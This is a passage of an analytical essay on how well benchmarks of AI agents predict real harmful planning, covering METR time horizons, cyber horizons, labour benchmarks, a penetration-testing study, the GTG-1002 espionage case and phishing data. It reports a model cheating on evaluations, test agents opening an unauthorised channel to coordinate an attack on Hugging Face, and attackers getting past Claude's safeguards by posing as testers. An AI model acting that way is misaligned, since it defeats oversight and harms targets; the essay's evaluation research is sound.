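METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper ranged from picking a file out of a list, which takes about three seconds, to jobs of many hours, such as making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

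p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

In METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the same curve, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours would have a 20% chance of completing a fifty-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, so the three-minute figure is rough. But an attacker needs that sort of reliability when a single failure would ruin the plan.

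*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. If agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, their success rate would decay exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon (the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time) would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, as one would expect if some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length.

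METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore let it complete about two-thirds of these tasks, but probably not many more.

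A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Adding more of the same work does not make a task longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, such as tracing a fault through a complicated system, each discovery changes what needs doing next. A harmful plan with many dependent steps is long in this sense.

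### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that are more common in hard real-world work. These include limited resources, novelty, and surroundings that change while the agent is working.

Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But models improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. In individual runs, agents also seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

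Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, since a program could score all of them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: none involves interacting with other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Comparing tasks in this suite can't establish how far performance would fall on a plan with all of these difficulties at once.

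Steady improvement on the benchmark's messier tasks is some evidence about messier work elsewhere, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will replace workers or threaten society. His criticism is stronger for harmful planning, because an agent that makes mistakes and repairs them will do well on METR's tasks but would do badly wherever a mistake alerts somebody.

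A model's time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure it. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A ten-hour horizon might therefore mean half an hour to two hours of work for someone who knows the system well. For a thief who has worked in the museum for years, the model's help could be much less useful than its horizon suggests.

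### The longest horizons

METR has had trouble measuring the best models of 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

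GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it often cheated, for instance by getting at the expected answer instead of doing the work. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
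| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

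As with ExploitGym's unintended flaws, a forbidden route should count only if an attacker could use something like it against a real target. Exploiting the scoring software should not count, because a real target has no such software.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

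*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so time horizons can double at a steady rate without ability growing steadily.

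By September, METR was relying on a handful of difficult tasks. METR (2026) used five of them over ten business days to assess how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. One was a competition to train a small language model faster on a limited budget, and another was about the quality of conceptual arguments.

METR revised its time-horizon plot in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.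 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Benchmarks and real research work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for running finished models.

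In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The time horizons projected from METR's data and a general index of AI ability are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

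Part of this gap probably comes from differences in whose time is measured. METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would account for much of the gap if the companies' estimates are for their own researchers, who know the work well. But even after adjusting by a factor of 18, OpenAI's tasks are nearly twice as hard as METR's horizon implies, so Naam is right that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as the length of real jobs that agents can do.

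### Cyber time horizons

The AI Security Institute also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and that it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun.

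Both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the suite, even with the token limit. This makes a horizon hard to calculate, because the estimate depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks success rates would be too high for a reliable estimate without the limit. An attacker can easily exceed the limit, since 2.5 million tokens cost about $2 at the price AISI paid to run Opus 4.5 on a cyber range.

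Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, timed ten security professionals on its tasks for comparison with AI models. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks was four times as long. The two studies used different tasks, people and budgets, so a time horizon in one field is a poor guide to the horizon in another.

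AISI measures time horizons on a narrow suite of tasks that test specific skills. A long horizon on this suite is therefore evidence of skill at difficult individual jobs, which a complete attack would have to combine.

### Working time and calendar time

These horizons count hours of work, but a plan also takes calendar time. The museum thieves might do 200 hours of work over six months and spend the rest waiting for an exhibition to open or for their accomplice to get a night shift. Meanwhile, the museum may lend the painting to another gallery, or the buyer may stop answering messages. Other changes, such as a strike by the guards, can help the thieves if they notice them and adjust the plan.

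If there is a 2% chance each week that some such change ruins the plan, the plan has a 59% chance of surviving 26 weeks. If the thieves needed all 26 weeks to do the work, a model that did it in one week would raise that chance to 98%. If they were waiting for the exhibition, faster work would make no difference. An AI system's speed is therefore most valuable in plans that are slow because there is a lot to do.

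METR's tasks involve very little waiting. METR says a full evaluation of about 1,000 runs should in theory take only about a day, so no task can depend on what happens next week. A simulated business like Vending-Bench can compress months into a much shorter run, but it includes only the changes its designers thought of.

Running an agent for weeks doesn't by itself test whether it can detect and recover from errors. Claudius ran its shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, but customers could have talked it into selling at a loss on the first afternoon. The length of the run would have mattered more if Claudius had needed to remember a promise, replace a supplier who disappeared, or recognise that a plan made in the first week no longer made sense.

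Waiting may not be difficult for software. OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. But a training run produces a steady stream of numbers, whereas an accomplice who has lost his nerve may just go quiet. The agent would have to decide what the silence meant and whether asking about it was too risky. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents struggled without clear feedback, which is a reason to expect trouble here, though newer models may handle it better.

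Evaluators could use a harmless project to study how an agent detects and recovers from errors during a long task. The agent might organise a small conference over three months, with a fixed budget and real suppliers. The evaluators would change some circumstances without telling it, for example by closing the venue, and check how soon it noticed and what it did about the commitments it had already made. The developer might replace the model before such a long test ended.

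### Many cheap attempts

Someone planning harm may not need a long, careful effort. A fraudster who contacts 10,000 people has 10,000 short tasks, and can use a model that would fail to follow a week-long plan. A model's short time horizon therefore does little to limit its use for this kind of crime.

Repeated attempts on one target are riskier. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that it alerts the target and ends the whole effort. Otherwise, nothing changes and the attacker can try again. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + *d*). If *p* is 1%, the result depends almost entirely on *d*:

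| Chance that an attempt alerts the target | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

A careful attacker with a single attempt and a 60% chance of success would do better than this persistent one whenever *d* is more than two-thirds of *p*. Persistence works well for guessing at a weakness that nobody monitors, but badly against a target that investigates every failure.

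Spreading the attempts over many targets avoids much of this problem, since an alarm at one company doesn't necessarily alert the others. It also saves calendar time, because an attacker with enough computing power can run the attempts in parallel. But more attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and all copies of a model may share the same weakness. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

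Parallel agents can also work together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated the attack over several days, and that hundreds of them eventually joined. When agents share what they learn, a failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed, so a calculation that treats attempts as independent may understate the danger.

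Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for care when each failure uses up something scarce. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may lose weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace, and each new order gives a supplier another chance to become suspicious. They may also be unable to tell whether an attempt worked without a test that would itself attract attention.

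## Checking the proxies against each other and against real attacks

Every test leaves out part of a harmful plan, so evaluators rarely rely on just one. A model that does well at capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and long software jobs seems more worrying than one that does well at only one of these. How much more worrying depends on why the scores agree and whether they also match what happens in real attacks.

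### Why tests agree

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general ability lay behind all their marks. The modern version of his idea is the one-factor model:

score = λ*g* + *e*

Here *g* is general ability, and the loading λ is how strongly the test score depends on it. The error *e* is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a skill that only this test requires. If all the quantities are standardized and the errors are independent, λ is the correlation between the test and general ability. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings.

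If a puzzle collection, a CTF benchmark and a cyber range each have a loading of 0.9, any two of them correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which most researchers would find impressive. But if success at real harmful plans has a loading of only 0.6, each test correlates with it at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and explains 29% of its variation (0.54²). Averaging the three tests raises this to 33%, and averaging even a thousand tests of the same kind could not raise it above 36%.

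The three tests would correlate at 0.81 whether real success had a loading of 0.95 or zero, so an evaluator who looks only at the tests can't tell which is the case. If the museum thieves' success depends on choosing a trustworthy driver, and no test involves choosing anyone, that skill affects neither the scores nor the correlations.

Tests can also agree because they share a source of error unrelated to planning. A model that refuses all security work will score low on every CTF benchmark because of its safeguards, regardless of how well it can plan. A poor harness used for several tests will lower all their scores.

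### Model size and general ability

AI models differ in size and age much more than people do, and newer, larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Two tests can therefore correlate across models even if they have little else in common.

Kearns (2025) examined this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns used scores for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on openly available models. The scores were for 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and recognising a shape from the code that draws it.

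The correlation between pairs of sets averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. When Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but much of it remains.

Kearns then fitted a standard factor model with five factors. The largest explained 72% of the variation that the sets of questions shared, and model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that the apparent general ability was a stand-in for size. The thesis proposes an alternative in which size influences several abilities, these abilities influence the scores, and each score has its own error. The alternative also uses a curve that flattens near the lowest and highest possible scores. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so no single factor dominated.

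The evidence for attributing the dominant factor to model size is weaker than the thesis suggests. A version with the curve but without model size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor seems to have broken up because the curve was included, not size. A general ability could also be real even if it were linked to size, just as children's vocabulary is real even though it grows with age.

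Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a set of questions that the model had not used. The alternative had a lower average error than an established method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one set of questions. Both methods did much better than predictions from model size alone, which had an average error of 3.56, so scores on some quizzes help predict scores on others beyond what size predicts.

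All of these quizzes used the same format, though, and none required a plan. A similar check on harmful planning would have to test whether scores predict performance on a different kind of task, such as whether CTF scores predict performance on a cyber range, and then whether both predict performance on a real job. Researchers would also learn more by comparing models of about the same size and age. Across a range from the oldest models to the newest, a poetry test might predict hacking skill just because newer models are better at both.

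### Two measures of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure whether AI systems can do paid work, and both have human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. OpenAI developed GDPval. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model's work matched or beat a professional's on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The same model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). The best model in that report, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%.

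Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two designs:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Source | Tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations | Projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
| Typical result | A report, spreadsheet or email | A video, 3D model, design or piece of audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
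| GPT-5.5's success rate | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The difference in length is probably not the main explanation. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. For example, a skilled person can sometimes quickly transcribe music that current models can't, but models can make in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. The center therefore decided not to calculate time horizons from these results.

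The kind of work matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at tasks with images, sound and video than at those with text. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators in the benchmark's early tests found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. The real projects may also contain difficulties that experts would leave out of tasks they invent.

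Poor elicitation explains some of the early failures. Brand and Burnham report that models at first had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each result so that the first could improve it. GPT-5.5 got its 6.3% under these later conditions.

Even so, the two benchmarks could measure the same ability, because the gap could arise simply from the Remote Labor Index having harder tasks than GDPval. Scores on both have also risen together. GPT-5.2 had earlier scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though not necessarily at the same setting. Researchers would need to compare many models' rankings on both benchmarks to find out whether they measure the same thing.

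What the gap does rule out is reading either percentage as the share of paid work that a model can do.

Both benchmarks also give a model one set of instructions and collect one result, and comparing them cannot reveal what this shared design omits. Scale Labs excluded projects that required direct contact with a client, so a model never has to ask what the client meant or respond when the client changes their mind.

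### A judge that ranked well and measured badly

Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. This was an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The center adjusted the judge until its average for four earlier systems matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
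|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newest models' success by a factor of two or three. Checking a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and inspecting it, a kind of task that current agents do badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. A judge that looked only at the picture would have accepted the submission.

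The judge agreed with people about the models used to adjust it, but stopped agreeing as soon as better models arrived. The same could happen with any proxy. A CTF score that predicted real hacking skill in 2025 might not do so for models that have since had much more practice at CTF tasks. The relationship between proxy and real skill needs rechecking with each generation of models, even if the proxy has ranked models well.

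### Professionals and agents on a university network

For hacking, researchers can compare AI systems with people on a real network if its owner agrees. Lin, Jones and colleagues did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The agents included six existing ones and ARTEMIS, a new harness in which a supervising agent directs others and a separate component checks their findings.

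ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Existing harnesses did worse than most of the professionals, so a study without ARTEMIS would have given a much less worrying picture. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals did. They also had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen, which is why ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals found. But ARTEMIS could investigate many computers at once, while a person had to choose one and come back to the others later.

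Nobody had planted the flaws, which makes the comparison more realistic than a CTF contest. Irregular's FrontierCyber has the same advantage. But the university's technical staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious activity they would normally have stopped. The participants had only a few hours to look for flaws, and they didn't have to steal anything valuable or stay hidden for weeks. The study is good evidence that by late 2025 an agent could find weaknesses in a real organisation at a professional level, but it measured only that part of an attack.

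The study can't establish how well benchmark scores predict such work either, because it covered one network and a few agents, which differed in their harnesses as well as their models. Researchers could get a better estimate by running a dozen models with the same harness on several consenting organisations' networks and comparing the results with the models' CTF scores. Each organisation would have to accept some risk, since mistakes on a live network can interrupt its work.

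### GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a real attack. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002 and believed they worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

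Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and got around its safeguards, partly by pretending the work was legitimate security testing. They also made perhaps four to six important decisions during each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to attacking and which data to take.

The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. If the museum thieves had hired someone to drive, carry, climb and keep watch, that person might have done nine-tenths of the work, but there would have been no theft without the thieves. GTG-1002's operators supplied the objective and the means and decided when to continue. Claude found many of the options and carried out most of the work. The case therefore shows what a skilled group could do with the model, but it is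 much weaker evidence of what the model could have done with only a vague aim.

People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A CTF player finds out immediately when a flag is wrong, but an attacker who trusts a false report may waste days or alert the target.

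Anthropic had an unusually good view of the attack because it could read the attackers' exchanges with Claude, but hardly anyone else could check its account. Outside security researchers complained that the report left out the technical details that companies usually publish to help others recognise an attack.

### What real attacks can establish

Less detail has been published about later cases. In December 2026 The Straits Times carried an AFP report that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had recently been targeted in separate AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report did not describe what the AI systems did or whether the attacks succeeded. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from polishing an email to running the whole intrusion, so these cases add little to the evidence about planning. Agents that AI developers were testing also broke into real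 organisations' systems during 2026.

One confirmed attack, like one success in a test, is enough to show that something is possible. GTG-1002 showed that language models can be useful against real targets as well as practice ones.

Confirmed cases cannot establish a success rate, however, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Ten successful AI-assisted intrusions would mean a 50% success rate if attackers tried 20 times, but 0.5% if they tried 2,000 times. Failed attempts often go unreported, and victims may not notice successful ones. A developer can look for misuse of its own service, but no developer has a record of what an attacker does with an openly available model on private computers. Even when the target is known, the result can be misleading. An open-source maintainer turned away the agent that AISI was testing, but other maintainers might have accepted its code.

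It is even harder to learn from such cases whether test scores predict harm, because attackers choose both their models and their targets. They may prefer a cheap model with weak safeguards to a better one that often refuses, so the model with the highest score might appear in the fewest attacks. If criminals use a weak model against small shops and a strong one against banks, both kinds of attack might succeed 30% of the time. Success rates would then not correlate with the models' scores, although the strong model would be far more dangerous.

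Controlled trials avoid these problems by fixing the task and counting the failures. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices in a laboratory is therefore valuable evidence about how a written proxy relates to practical work, even though it had few successes. A comparable trial for hacking would randomly assign people to use different models against the same consenting organisations.

### Phishing emails that did not seem to matter

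Another way to check a proxy is to see whether crime changes after a new ability becomes widely available. In phishing, a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Language models can write fluent messages in any language, and researchers had warned for years that this could lead to far more attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for the increase in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and did not find it. The FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing complaints in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away website addresses. The numbers then stayed roughly stable.

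Lukošiūtė and Swanda reasoned that if the loss of free web addresses reduced phishing so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what had been holding criminals back. A test of how well a model writes phishing emails would then measure a real ability that makes little difference to how much phishing occurs. They also allowed for the simpler explanation that criminals take time to adopt new tools.

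Fluency may be the wrong thing to measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2012 argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose. A scammer has to spend hours on everyone who replies, and an absurd message puts off those who would become suspicious before paying. A model that made the message convincing could therefore waste the scammer's time.

Herley's argument depends on the scammer's time being scarce. If an AI system also conducts the conversations that follow, doubtful victims take up little of that time, and the scammer has less reason to deter them. The finding about fluent emails may therefore not apply to systems that can carry out more of the fraud.

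Later figures are mixed. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 recorded about 193,000 complaints of phishing and similar deception, down from about 299,000 in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 1 million in the first. Neither source shows how many of the messages came from a model.

Neither count measures harm. Losses reported to the FBI from all internet crime rose by about a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, while phishing complaints fell. AI might make each message more profitable without changing the number sent, or make some frauds so convincing that the victims never complain. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that better writing caused a large increase in phishing by 2024, but weaker reason to think that better writing made no difference.

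They draw a broader lesson from research on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make an AI system misread them. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, and over 7,700 of the citing works deal with such images. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which a criminal had used these mathematical tricks to harm a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did something simpler, such as wearing a mask. As with phishing, attackers had not needed the ability that researchers were most interested in measuring.

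Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose that evaluators test whether a model has an ability, and also estimate how often attackers would use it and how much damage it would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that saves money, reaches more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who those attackers are and whether the tool lets them do anything new. By these criteria, attackers are likely to use models to write fluent phishing emails, but this would add little damage, because people could already write them and a phishing operation needs much more than text.

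### Turning scores into estimates of damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on all of these things. They described nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated the yearly damage from each:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They began with a baseline for attackers without useful AI, drawn mainly from past crime. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a particular score. The scores came from the CTF benchmark Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to report.

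When data are missing, researchers can ask experts to estimate how test performance relates to real attacks. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity they had to estimate, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. For each task, they imagined an AI system that could solve it and all the easier ones, then gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They could revise their answers after a discussion. One scenario needed about 50 estimates from each expert, so the experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. In it, moderately skilled criminals attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

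Murray and colleagues used simulated experts to cover the rest. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five people with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. They then compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario.

The simulated estimates of an attacker's chance of completing each step were close to the human ones, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. Human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

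The gap is so wide because the quantities are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put each of those three quantities 55% lower, their estimate of the total would be one-eleventh as large. Multiplication also widens disagreements between people. An expert who thinks AI raises each of the four quantities by half expects five times as much damage, while one who thinks it raises each by a tenth expects only about 46% more.

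Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. One human expert gave an estimate only a third as high as the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes expected less damage from a system that could solve a harder task, even though it was assumed to be able to solve the easier ones too. They also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is only weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model. Their agreement may come from what they have in common, as it may with similar tests.

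For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had only simulated estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI might mislead capable attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from the method, because the simulated estimates often had narrower ranges than the baseline. A range that leaves out rare disasters has a lower average, even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if an attack normally costs $1 million but costs $100 million one time in a hundred, the average is about $2 million, and leaving out the rare case lowers it to $1 million.

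The largest increase from the AI systems of 2025 was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could research victims and write personal emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had checked a similar expectation against crime figures and found no sign of it, and Swanda helped write both studies. The benchmark scores could not settle the matter because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had to treat skill at technical tasks as some indication of skill at other tasks.

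They also estimated the damage from an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 is close to that on Cybench, where it solved about 94% of the challenges in the test by Kassianik and colleagues. Researchers could soon compare the estimates with insurance claims and police records, although they would have to allow for better defences and for losses that companies keep secret.

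Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could find exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts disagreed most about how many criminals would attack, how often, and how much each successful attack would cost the victim. These quantities depend largely on what criminals choose to do, which a CTF score can't measure.
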